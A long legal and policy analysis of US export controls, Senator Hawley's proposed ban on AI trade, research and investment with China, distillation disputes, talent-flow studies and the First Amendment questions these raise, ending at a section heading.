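DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold. The largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, comes to 3.8 × 10^25. Reaching the threshold would take 100,000 H100s about a month at 40 per cent of their rated speed. In early 2025 only a few companies, almost all of them American, could do that.

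The rule also covered models trained abroad. According to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), model weights were subject to US law if they came from a "plant" whose main equipment included controlled AI chips. BIS thus treated a data centre as a factory and the model as its product. Further training didn't remove a covered model from the control. BIS also warned cloud companies about customers from outside a group of trusted countries. If a company helped such a customer train a covered model and the customer then exported it without a licence, the company could be aiding a violation.

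An American developer would have needed a licence to send covered weights almost anywhere, with an exception for companies from the trusted countries that stored the weights securely. BIS never enforced this requirement. Morrison Foerster note that it removed the weights entry when it repealed most of the rule in November 2026.

The repeal probably made little difference to China's access, although an American company can now generally send its own weights to an ordinary Chinese business legally. The companies that own the best closed models don't want to give the weights to Chinese competitors, and thieves would have ignored the licence requirement. Stealing the weights is still a crime under trade-secret law. The rule's security requirements for weights stored abroad were more useful, because they could have made theft harder.

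### Narrower ways to fill the gaps

The ENFORCE Act, introduced in 2024 by the Republican congressman Michael McCaul with support from both parties, would have added certain AI systems to the list of areas in which BIS can control Americans' activities. BIS could then have required a licence for helping a Chinese company develop such a system, without having to argue that the work was connected to weapons of mass destruction.

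The bill defined these systems mainly by dangerous abilities, such as making it much easier to build biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or escaping human control. It also covered systems that someone could foreseeably modify to have such abilities. This worried open-weight developers, because it is hard to rule out what other people might do with a model after release. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 3 in May 2024, but it expired at the end of that Congress.

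The ENFORCE Act was usefully adjustable, since BIS could have controlled a few dangerous systems and left ordinary research alone. But the bill left most of the important choices to BIS, so a later administration could have used the same power much more broadly. An engineer considering a job in Beijing would have had to wait for the regulations to find out whether taking it was legal.

Another set of proposals deals with distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. In February 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee on the CCP that DeepSeek was copying American models this way. Later that month Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, and said it had identified the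 companies from internet addresses and other technical evidence.

Anthropic competes with these companies and supports strict export controls, so it has an interest in making the accusation. If Anthropic's figures are right, they are large enough to matter. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that about 800,000 examples, mostly written by its R1 model, were enough to teach much smaller models to reason well. Millions of Claude's answers could therefore be very useful in the later stages of training. The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek would be less useful by that measure, and answers cannot replace the trillions of words needed to train a large model from scratch.

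American law doesn't deal well with a Chinese company that buys an AI model's answers through a false account. The company breaks the seller's terms of use, but suing it in the United States is slow, and it may have no assets there. Trade-secret law is a poor fit because the seller shows the answers to every paying customer. Prosecutors could treat the false identities as fraud, but they would still have to find the people responsible and get them into an American court.

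The White House science office responded in April 2026 by accusing Chinese organisations of distilling American models on an industrial scale and promising to share information with the developers. A bill introduced in the House that month, the Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act, would have the government identify foreign companies that copy models in this way and would allow sanctions against them. Because the bill targets the companies doing the copying, it would not threaten an American who publishes a paper explaining how distillation works, or a developer who distils its own models, which is a standard way to make them cheaper to run. Listing a company could make it harder for that company to buy American technology, but would do little to stop someone from opening another false account.

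Since January 2025, Treasury Department rules have also forbidden Americans to invest in Chinese companies that develop AI for military or mass-surveillance purposes, or that train any model with more than 10^25 operations. Investors must notify the Treasury if they invest in companies that train models with between 10^23 and 10^25 operations, such as DeepSeek's V3. Wilful violations carry the same maximum penalties as under ECRA, and Congress wrote the programme into statute in December 2025. The rules restrict only investment, so an engineer can still work for a Chinese AI company that they are forbidden to invest in.

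## What would the Hawley bill forbid, and who could go to prison?

Senator Josh Hawley's bill, S.321, would ban trade in AI technology with China in both directions, AI research in China or with Chinese institutions, and some investments in Chinese companies. Anyone who wilfully broke the trade or investment ban could get up to 20 years in prison. The research ban would carry very large fines but no prison term, although much of the research it covers could also break the trade ban.

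### Hawley's reasons and the bill's progress

Hawley introduced the bill on 29 January 2025, two days after DeepSeek's R1 model set off a sharp fall in Nvidia's shares. He argued that the money and data flowing into Chinese AI "will ultimately be used against the United States" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, 2025). The Latin Times reported that he also asked why the United States allowed companies like Microsoft to help China develop DeepSeek and other AI, and called this "insane".

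Hawley's argument implies that any help to Chinese AI development is harmful, whether it is a lecture on statistics or a chip design, which is why his bill is so broad. BIS, by contrast, tries to separate dangerous items and customers from ordinary ones.

The bill's research ban covers individual citizens and permanent residents as well as American companies, although the summary from Hawley's office describes it as applying to American companies. The investment ban covers only companies linked to the military, surveillance or human rights abuses, while the summary describes a ban on investing in Chinese AI development.

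The bill has made no progress since its introduction. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) lists a single Republican sponsor and no amendments, and Modern Action lists its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee as the latest action. It is not one of the three chip measures in the December 2026 defence bill. If it has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

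### Which parts carry a prison term

The official text, the U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), contains three separate bans with different penalties.

| Part of the bill | Who must obey | What it bans | Maximum criminal penalty for a person | When it starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3 | Anyone | Importing AI technology or intellectual property from China, or exporting it there | 20 years and $1 million, if wilful | 180 days after enactment |
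| Section 4 | US persons | AI research or development in China or with Chinese institutions, and transfers of research information | $1 million and loss of federal grants and licences, with no prison term | No date given |
| Section 5 | US persons | Holding stakes in certain Chinese companies, or lending to them | 20 years and $1 million, if wilful | One year after enactment |

News reports often merged the penalties from different sections of the bill. TechInformed (2025), for example, wrote that the bill could bring up to 20 years in prison, with fines of $1 million for individuals and $100 million for companies. Those figures all appear in the bill or the laws it refers to, but the $100 million fine belongs to section 4, which has no prison term. Section 3 uses the penalties in the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). Section 5 uses those in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code for breaking emergency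 economic orders issued under the law behind most US sanctions. Both allow up to 20 years in prison.

The bans also require different states of mind. Prosecutors seeking a prison sentence under the trade ban in section 3 would have to prove that the defendant acted wilfully, which generally means knowing the conduct was illegal. The research ban in section 4 requires only that a person acted intentionally. A professor who had never heard of the law could therefore break the research ban, but would have a good defence against prison under the trade ban.

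One act can break both section 3 and section 4. If an American researcher emails unpublished training code to Tsinghua University in Beijing, the email sends AI technology to China, which section 3 forbids, and transfers research information to a Chinese university, which section 4 forbids. If the researcher knew this was illegal, prosecutors could charge both offences and seek prison under section 3. Because section 4 carries no prison term of its own, it mainly spares people whose work sends nothing across the border.

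Section 4 also lets the government ask a court to order someone to stop. A person who ignored the order could go to jail for contempt of court.

### The trade ban

Section 3 covers any technology or intellectual property that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities, whether or not anyone intends that use. Intellectual property includes every copyrighted work, and developers train language models on books, so on a literal reading a novel written in Beijing counts as AI intellectual property. A court would probably look for a way to avoid that result, but the definition has no exception for ordinary books.

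In export law, "technology" normally means information, but the bill's definition also includes processors, memory, hard drives, operating systems and cloud services made to run AI. Apple assembles many iPhones in China, and recent models run AI features on their own chips, so importing those phones could become illegal 180 days after enactment.

The ban would also cover the H200 sales that BIS now reviews case by case. The Commerce Department would have 90 days to write regulations. One of the penalty clauses mentions licences, which suggests that the drafters expected some, but no clause expressly lets the department issue them.

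The bill takes its definition of "export" from ECRA, which makes it unclear whether the export ban covers published work. In the U.S. Code, the definition applies to "an item subject to controls". Published information is outside the present export regulations, so a defendant could argue that sending a published paper to China isn't an export. Prosecutors could reply that the bill expressly covers copyrighted works, most of which are published. Judges usually resolve serious doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favour, so the defendant might well win. But the argument works only for exports, because the bill doesn't define "importation" and section 4 doesn't use the term "export".

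It is also unclear whether an American who showed AI source code to a Chinese colleague in Ohio would break the trade ban. The bill bans only exports "to or within" China. BIS's deemed-export rule treats releasing technology to a Chinese citizen in the United States as an export to China, but the bill doesn't mention that rule. It instead borrows ECRA's definition, which counts such a release as an export without naming a destination.

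### The research ban

Section 4 would add two offences to the federal criminal code. The first is doing AI research or development in China, or doing it anywhere else for or in collaboration with an "entity of concern". The second is transferring information "relating to research" on AI to or from China or one of these entities.

Entities of concern include every Chinese university, research institution and company, as well as the government, the Communist Party and the armed forces. A company counts if any of these is true:

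- It is organised under Chinese law.
- It has its headquarters or main place of business in China.
- Its shares trade mainly on a Chinese exchange.

The bill counts Hong Kong and Macau as part of China. Officials add an organisation to BIS's Entity List because they think it poses a particular risk, but the bill covers Chinese organisations regardless of risk, so it treats a food-delivery company the same as a missile laboratory.

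The bill would apply to US persons. It starts from a U.S. Code definition that covers citizens, permanent residents and US organisations, and adds companies that a US person controls, even abroad, and apparently refugees. Google DeepMind in London would count because Google's parent company owns it. Microsoft's subsidiary in Beijing would be both a US person, because an American company controls it, and an entity of concern, because it is organised under Chinese law.

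The research ban doesn't cover work with Chinese citizens as such. An American professor could keep working with a Chinese doctoral student at an American university, unless the student was also working for a Chinese institution. A student whose Chinese government scholarship came with duties to that government would be a harder case. Even where section 4 allows the collaboration, the professor would still face the uncertainty about the trade ban.

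Section 4 has no licensing system and no express exception for published research. It also has no exception for safety work, so an American and a Chinese university couldn't jointly test whether a model helps people build weapons. Because the section has no start date, it would normally take effect the day the bill became law, and Americans already working in Chinese laboratories would have no time to leave.

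Parts of the bill may be carelessly drafted. The clause that includes Hong Kong and Macau applies only to section 4, so it is less certain that the trade ban covers them. The list of hardware includes a "tenor processing unit", presumably meaning a tensor processing unit, Google's kind of AI chip. The bill also cites the wrong section for its definition of AI. A committee would probably correct such mistakes if it took up the bill.

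The commerce secretary would enforce the trade ban, the attorney general would write the rules for the research ban, and the president would carry out the investment ban. AGORA, a database of AI laws, summarises the bill as one for the commerce secretary to enforce, which is true only of the trade ban.

### Fines, lost grants and deportation

An organisation that broke the research ban would face a criminal fine of up to $100 million. The government could also sue for a civil fine of up to the same amount, punitive damages and three times any loss it had suffered. An individual could face criminal and civil fines of up to $1 million each.

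Universities might worry more about losing federal money. An offender would forfeit every federal grant, contract and licence, and couldn't receive new federal grants or loans for five years. Several American universities get more than $1 billion a year in federal research money, and losing that for five years would cost each of them at least fifty times the maximum criminal fine. Under general federal law an organisation can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits on its behalf, so one professor's project could put the whole university at risk.

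The forfeiture clause also applies to individuals, and its limits are unclear. It covers "any license" from a federal agency, which could include an engineer's amateur radio licence. It also covers any "public benefit", which the bill does not define, so a court might have to decide whether that includes a retired engineer's Social Security payments.

Non-citizens would face a further penalty, because the bill would add the research offence to the list of "aggravated felonies" in immigration law. Smith (2021), in *Immigration Consequences of Criminal Activity*, explains that the list already includes some misdemeanours. The research offence would rank lower still, because it would carry no prison term and federal law classes such crimes as infractions, the lowest grade.

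A noncitizen who is convicted can be deported and, after removal, barred indefinitely from returning. They also lose access to asylum and to the main procedure for cancelling a deportation, and can't become a US citizen. A full presidential pardon would prevent deportation based on the conviction. A refugee might still qualify for protection from being sent to a country where they would face persecution, because the automatic bar to that protection applies only to sentences of at least five years.

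The clause would mostly affect permanent residents, since most temporary visa holders aren't US persons and so can't normally commit the offence themselves. If a citizen and a permanent resident co-wrote a paper with a Chinese university, both could be fined, but only the permanent resident could be deported. A civil suit wouldn't have this effect, because it doesn't result in a criminal conviction.

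### The investment ban

Section 5 would stop US persons from knowingly holding a stake in certain Chinese companies or lending to them. The company must do AI research or make products that use it, and must also meet one of these conditions:

- It assists China's military-civil fusion strategy.
- It helps to develop surveillance capabilities.
- It is "implicated in human rights abuses".

The Treasury's current rules mainly cover new investments and exempt most purchases of publicly traded shares. Section 5 of the bill would also make people sell banned investments they already own. It covers indirect stakes and financial contracts that track a company's shares, so an American whose pension is in an emerging-markets fund could hold a banned interest in Alibaba.

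It is unclear whether Alibaba meets the second part of the test. The company is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, but the bill doesn't refer to that list or create another. The bill also sets no standard for deciding whether a company is "implicated" in abuses. The president could issue regulations to settle this. Without them, a fund manager would have to investigate each company and guess how a court would rule. An ordinary saver is unlikely to go to prison, since prosecutors would have to prove a wilful violation.

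### What counts as AI?

All three bans depend on the bill's definition of AI. The bill starts with one that Congress adopted in 2018, which covers systems that learn from data or do tasks that normally need human perception or thought. It then adds any other automated system, software or process that uses computation to "determine outcomes, make or aid decisions", inform policy, collect data or interact with people.

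That addition closely follows the definition of an "automated system" in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a non-binding paper on protecting the public from harmful software. The definition was deliberately broad because even simple tools can lead to unfair treatment. But the *Blueprint* excluded "passive computing infrastructure", such as web hosting, data storage and networking, and applied its principles only to systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services. Hawley's bill leaves out both limits.

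If an American hospital and a Shanghai hospital ran a joint cancer trial and wrote a program together to collect patients' results, the bill's literal wording would make that AI development with an entity of concern, because the program uses computation to collect data. A spreadsheet that helped doctors choose a dose would count too.

Judges often interpret a catch-all phrase in light of the examples before it, so a court might limit this one to software that resembles AI. Prosecutors would also have little interest in a hospital spreadsheet. But until a court settled the matter, researchers would have to rely on a narrow reading of the phrase and on prosecutors' lack of interest, and the hospital would risk losing its federal funding.

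### Five cases

Each case below assumes that an American citizen or company acts deliberately after the bill has taken effect.

| Case | Would it break the research ban? | Would it break the trade ban, which carries prison? |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer takes an AI job in Beijing | Yes | Uncertain, but likely if the engineer brings technology from the United States |
| A professor writes an AI paper with a Chinese university | Yes | Uncertain |
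| A company releases a model's weights to everyone | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| A consultant advises Alibaba on AI research by phone | Yes | Depends on what the consultant tells the client |
| Someone downloads DeepSeek from a Chinese server | Probably | Probably, if a download counts as an import |

An American who builds models for Moonshot in Beijing would break the bill's research ban in two ways, by doing AI development in China and by doing it for a Chinese company. Doing the same job from Singapore would still break the ban, because the employer is Chinese. A salesperson or a technician who keeps the servers running might not be covered, because the bill defines "development" as creative work that produces new knowledge.

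Whether an engineer could go to prison depends on whether technology crosses the border. Code that the engineer writes in Beijing from public knowledge was never in the United States, so it would be hard to call it an export. An engineer who does the same job remotely from Seattle sends code to China every day, and each upload looks like an export. The remote worker could face a greater risk of prison than the one who moved to China, even though the bill is meant to keep American talent out of Chinese laboratories.

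A Stanford professor who ran an AI experiment with a Tsinghua professor would break the Hawley bill's ban on collaborating with Chinese universities, however harmless the subject. Publishing the results would not make the collaboration legal, and sending drafts to Beijing would be a second offence. Sending the drafts would break the trade ban as well only if a court rejected the argument that research meant for publication isn't subject to export controls.

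The ban on transferring information to or from a Chinese university applies only to direct transfers, so less direct contact may be legal. An American who reviews a Tsinghua paper for a journal has a reasonable defence, because the reviewer sends comments to the editor, who passes them on. Downloading the paper from Tsinghua's own website is riskier, because the information comes directly from the university.

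When an American company posts a model's weights online, developers in China can download them within minutes. The company could argue that it gave the weights to a website and that the downloaders sent them to China. Prosecutors would answer that the company knew this was practically certain to happen. Boston College's *Key Definitions* lists cloud downloads as possible exports, but current regulations exclude published weights, and the bill doesn't clearly keep that exclusion.

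A company that blocked Chinese users would have a much stronger defence, even if someone else reposted the model. Ben Brooks, a Harvard fellow who used to run public policy at Stability AI, said that the bill "would actually kill open-source", according to TechInformed. That probably overstates the effect on one-way releases, but is probably close to right for projects that accept outside contributions. If an American project's managers work with an Alibaba engineer on AI code, they are collaborating with someone who works for an entity of concern, which the bill plainly forbids.

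An American consultant in New York can generally advise Alibaba by phone on how leading laboratories choose their training data, as long as the advice draws on public knowledge. Section 4 of the Hawley bill would forbid the call because it transfers information relating to AI research to a Chinese company, even if every fact was already in a textbook. Advice about office rents in California would still be allowed because it does not relate to AI research.

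A conversation can also be an export, so the consultant could face prison if the advice included technical information needed to build or run an AI system. General opinions about the industry are less likely to count as exports. If the caller had pretended to represent an American investor, the consultant could argue that they did not intentionally transfer anything to Alibaba. Courts usually require prosecutors to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the conduct criminal, but the bill contains no explicit requirement to do so.

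Downloading DeepSeek is the case that attracted the most attention, partly because of 404 Media's article *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek*. The headline is a fair reading of section 3. DeepSeek's models are AI technology developed in China, and someone who knew about the ban and imported one anyway could in theory get 20 years in prison. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology told 404 Media that the penalties were "potentially ruinous" for researchers and users.

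The main uncertainty is whether downloading a file is "importation". In 2015 a federal appeals court held that digital files sent from Pakistan weren't imported "articles" under a different trade law. Hawley's bill refers to "technology or intellectual property", which describes a file much better than "articles" does, so that decision might not help someone who downloads one.

The file's location could also matter. Someone who downloads DeepSeek from an American company's server in Virginia doesn't bring anything into the country, because someone else has already brought the file in. If the file comes from China, a user who didn't know about the ban would avoid prison but could still face ECRA's civil fines, which don't require wilfulness. Anyone who downloaded the model before the ban began could keep running it, because section 3 covers importing and exporting, not use.

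## Would criminalising this help work, and would courts uphold it?

Criminal penalties would probably stop some Americans from working for Chinese AI developers, and courts would probably uphold a narrow law against it. A general ban like Hawley's is much harder to justify. Few of the people who build AI in China seem to be US persons, and the ban might drive away Chinese researchers the United States relies on. Its limits on sharing and reading research would also be hard to defend under the First Amendment.

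### The case for prison

Supporters can argue that the law has to deter people from transferring knowledge, because punishing them afterwards doesn't repair the damage. If a smuggled server turns up in Shenzhen, BIS can block the buyer's next order, and the server will be obsolete in a few years anyway. But if an American engineer explains to a Chinese company how to keep a training run stable across 100,000 chips, nobody can take the explanation back.

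Fines are a weak deterrent when the employer is rich. Suppose a Chinese company offers an engineer $3 million a year, and the engineer thinks there is a one-in-ten chance of a $1 million fine. The company can easily cover the expected cost of $100,000, but the engineer would have to serve a prison sentence personally.

Personal liability also covers people whom company rules miss. Google's compliance staff can stop an employee from emailing a design to Beijing, but they can't control someone who has resigned. California, where many AI companies are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. Trade-secret law leaves engineers free to use their general skill and experience, which may be what a Chinese company wants most. The Ding case also showed how hard it is to prove that someone meant to help a foreign government. If the law banned working for certain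 companies, an employment contract would provide most of the evidence.

Supporters also point to China's record of espionage. According to Justice Department figures quoted in The Debrief's *New Senate Bill*, 80 per cent of economic espionage prosecutions since 2018 and 60 per cent of trade-secret cases had some connection to China. But people can already go to prison for those crimes, and the percentages partly reflect which cases prosecutors chose to pursue.

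The best evidence that personal liability works comes from the 2022 rule on Americans' work in Chinese chip factories. Companies pulled American staff off jobs within days, before anyone was charged. But those staff were mostly law-abiding people in visible jobs. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. A job in Beijing shows up in online profiles and on research papers, but a phone call about training data leaves little trace. Gupta and Reddie (2025) add in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that the government teams who would monitor compliance are small and that few officials know much about AI.

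Hawley's bill doesn't fit the case for personal liability very well, since that case supports harsher penalties for taking an AI job in Beijing than for downloading DeepSeek. The bill's research ban covers the job but carries no prison term, while its trade ban could mean 20 years in prison for the download.

### How much does Chinese AI depend on Americans?

Researchers have studied DeepSeek's staff more closely than the staff of other Chinese developers. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked up the researchers named on the company's first five papers in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. They updated the study for the Hoover Institution in June 2026, after DeepSeek had published two more papers.

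| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Authors credited | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55 per cent) | 145 (54 per cent) |
| Ever at a US institution | 49 (24 per cent) | 80 (30 per cent) |

More than half of these researchers apparently built their careers entirely in China. Of the 49 in the first study with American experience, 31 had spent only a year in the United States. Those with American experience had a median of 565 citations, against 249 for all the authors, so American training may matter more than one would expect from their numbers.

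The figures for American experience are probably too high, because OpenAlex can mix up people who share a name. The US institutions it matched to DeepSeek's authors include a cancer hospital, a fuel-cell company and a charity for infants. Its records also show DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving back and forth between China and the US, which doesn't fit published accounts of his career.

Neither study recorded citizenship or permanent residency, which determine whether Hawley's research ban would apply. A Chinese citizen who studies in California on a student visa and then goes home normally never becomes a US person. The trade ban applies to everyone, so prosecutors could charge a student who left with unpublished code, but they couldn't easily arrest someone living in Hangzhou. Only 15 authors in the 2025 study had a current US affiliation, which is a rough guide to how many were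 within easy reach of US law enforcement. Some of the 15 are probably mistaken matches.

The loss of researchers from the United States to China also looks smaller when the count starts with those working in the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, revisited a sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were then working at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

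Those ten included some very valuable people, such as Yang Zhilin, who took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, returned to China and founded Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, in 2023. Supporters of a ban would presumably have wanted to stop him more than almost anyone. But a ban on US persons would not have applied to him unless he had become a US permanent resident.

### What could a ban keep from China?

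Chinese developers can read published American research without any American's help. The bill might stop a Stanford professor from writing a paper with Tsinghua University, but if the professor wrote it alone and presented it at a conference, researchers there could read it the same day. Americans also learn from Chinese research. In 2024 DeepSeek published GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that needs less compute, and American researchers soon adopted it. Beijing has no matching ban on reading American papers, so Hawley's restrictions on research from China could leave Americans knowing less about Chinese methods than the Chinese know about American ones.

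Gupta and Reddie report that 19 per cent of American AI papers have a Chinese co-author, while 10 per cent of Chinese AI papers have an American one. Both percentages count the same joint papers, and they differ because China publishes nearly twice as many AI papers in total. They therefore don't show that Americans seek out Chinese partners more than the reverse, which is how Gupta and Reddie interpret them. But a ban on joint papers would disrupt a larger share of American AI research than of Chinese AI research.

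American and Chinese software development is just as entangled. According to Gupta and Reddie, engineers at Chinese institutions have contributed code to PyTorch, the most popular toolkit for building neural networks, and to vLLM, which many companies use to run language models. Under the bill, an American company would have to work out which parts of its software came from China and might have to replace them. Chinese developers could fall back on MindSpore, Huawei's alternative to PyTorch. MindSpore is growing about as fast as PyTorch by volume of code, though code volume is weak evidence of quality.

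A ban would be most useful for knowledge that nobody publishes. Engineers who have run very large training jobs know which problems to expect, which shortcuts fail and how to tell a broken chip from a bad method. A few such engineers might have saved DeepSeek months on its failed attempt to train a model on Huawei's chips. Relatively few Americans have this experience, so a law could restrict their work without covering every professor and programmer.

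### What happened under the China Initiative

The Justice Department has already tried using criminal law against scientific ties with China. From November 2018 to February 2022 it ran the China Initiative, a programme meant to stop economic espionage and technology theft. The programme is the closest American precedent for the side effects of Hawley's bill, although prosecutors used existing laws and working with a Chinese university was not itself a crime.

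The Justice Department's China Initiative caught some real spies and thieves, including Xu Yanjun, the intelligence officer who tried to steal aircraft-engine secrets. But other convictions were for "relatively minor administrative infractions", according to Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022). MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases by late 2021, and only 19 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Prosecutors charged about two dozen academics, mostly for failing to disclose Chinese connections.

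Several of those cases collapsed. Police arrested Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, in January 2021 for allegedly leaving Chinese affiliations off an application for an Energy Department grant. His laboratory closed and his research group broke up. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later, according to the National Academies' *Gang Chen* (2022). The jury deadlocked in the trial of Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, and a judge then acquitted him.

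The conviction of Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, was one of the best known. A jury found that he had lied to investigators about his Chinese ties and failed to report income from a Chinese university. He served two days in jail and six months of house arrest. In 2025 he took a post at Tsinghua's graduate school in Shenzhen. A ban on working for Chinese institutions could have kept him from taking that job.

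The programme frightened many scientists who had not been accused of anything. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. They found that 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying again, mostly because they feared legal trouble over mistakes on the forms. The paper warns that people with strong feelings were more likely to answer, which would exaggerate the effect, and many of those who had thought about leaving may not go.

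SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a Stanford summary of the published study, reports that 900 scientists of Chinese descent left the United States in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021, and that departures rose 75 per cent after the programme began. But departures were already growing, as Chinese universities offered more money and better laboratories. If the 75 per cent compares 2021 with 2018, about 1,500 left in 2018, and at the earlier rate of growth about 1,800 would have left in 2021. The actual figure was roughly 800 higher. The pandemic or anti-Asian hostility may have caused some of these extra departures.

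*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) makes a more careful comparison, among scientists who stayed. It matched 6,926 US scientists who had often written papers with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign collaborators were all from other countries. The two groups had looked alike before 2019. Afterwards, those with Chinese co-authors received 17.5 per cent less federal funding a year than the others. By the end of 2021, 8 per cent of them had stopped publishing, compared with 5 per cent of the others. Many changed research topics, which helped some keep their funding, but this didn't work in sensitive fields such as electronics. The study measured the effect of US-China tensions in general, so the China Initiative may account for only part of the difference.

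### Weighing the losses against the gains

AI researchers seem less likely to leave than these studies might suggest. Of the 100 that Sheehan and Zhuang followed, 87 stayed throughout the China Initiative, and many of them moved to well-paid jobs at American companies. A ban on help for China could also be less frightening than the China Initiative if it clearly defined what scientists could and couldn't do, but Hawley's bill doesn't.

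Even so, the United States has more to lose than to gain. In that sample, a law that prevented all ten moves to China would leave the country with fewer people if it drove away 11 of the other 87, or about one in eight. It could also deter others from coming. The share of top researchers at NeurIPS working for US institutions fell from 59 per cent in 2019 to 42 per cent in 2022, while the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 per cent. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* puts China's share of top researchers at about 37 per cent now. According to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise politics*, 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities.

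A general ban would also end most joint research on AI safety between the US and China. China has been the most common foreign partner of American safety researchers since 2017, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). The number of papers lost would be modest, because most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

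Some of this research carries risks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models to follow instructions more reliably, also made them much more useful. Jointly testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon could reveal weapons secrets. Bucknall and colleagues think it is safer to cooperate on shared safety procedures and on verification, meaning ways for each country to check that the other is keeping an agreement. Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

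Verification research is probably the most valuable work that a general ban would stop. The US and Chinese governments would need it, for example, to check each other's compliance with the Trump-Xi pledge on military AI. Scientists from both countries would have to trust the method, and that seems unlikely if Americans weren't allowed to develop it with Chinese colleagues.

### Is computer code speech?

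Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology called Hawley's bill "a broad attack on the very idea of scientific dialogue" with China, 404 Media reported. Scientific discussion is speech under the First Amendment. If a law restricts speech because of its subject, judges normally ask whether the government has a compelling reason and has chosen the least restrictive way to act on it. They are more lenient if the law has another purpose and only incidentally affects speech.

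The best-known case on code and export controls began when the government told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, that he needed an export licence to post an encryption program online. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that the rules made scientists get permission before publishing, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate safeguards. She compared a cryptographer's source code to a mathematician's equations. According to RCFP's *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*, she said a licensing system for speech must limit any delay to a short, fixed period and allow a quick appeal in which the government must justify its decision.

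The ruling in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* is persuasive but not binding, because Chief Judge Hug withdrew it in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the rehearing never took place. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code but added that national security can sometimes justify regulating it.

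Model weights are harder to defend as speech. Programmers read source code to understand each other's ideas, but nobody reads a trillion weights that way. In February 2026 a third appeals court ruled against a company that distributed computer files for making guns, and set out a test for how far the First Amendment protects a given piece of code. An American company fighting a ban on publishing weights could argue that researchers study and build on them, but it would still have a weaker case than someone defending a published paper.

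### Expert help for foreign organisations

The government's best precedent is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly give expert advice or training to a foreign group that the State Department has designated as terrorist. The Humanitarian Law Project wanted to teach one such group how to settle disputes peacefully and petition the United Nations. The Supreme Court accepted that this was speech but upheld the ban 6–3. It reasoned that even peaceful help could free up a group's resources for violence and make the group look more legitimate. It also gave considerable weight to the government's judgement on foreign affairs.

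A prosecutor could say much the same about AI. If an American improves Alibaba's shopping software, Alibaba can move its own engineers to military work. China's policy of military-civil fusion makes this more plausible.

Defenders of scientific exchange would have two good replies. First, the terrorism law covers groups that officials have designated one by one, whereas Hawley's bill covers every Chinese university and company. The Court reasoned that terrorist groups are so dangerous that any help to them supports violence, and it would be difficult to say that of a Chinese dental school. Second, the terrorism law leaves people free to say what they like as long as they don't coordinate with the group. By that reasoning, an American who works for a Chinese company is in a much weaker position than one who posts a paper for everyone.

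*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) also gives the government some support. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban. The Court relied on the risk that China could collect data on TikTok's 170 million American users, and accepted the government's predictions about that risk without much proof. But it applied the more lenient test, because the law's data-security purpose had nothing to do with what people said on the app, and it stressed that its ruling was narrow. A ban on transferring "information relating to research" on AI depends on the subject of the information, so the government would probably face the stricter test.

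The Supreme Court has also protected Americans' right to receive foreign ideas. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), which involved a Chinese magazine, it struck down a law that made people ask the Post Office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Congress would struggle to fine Americans for downloading a paper on neural networks from Tsinghua's website, because a fine restricts that right more than a written request does.

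### Paid work is different from publication

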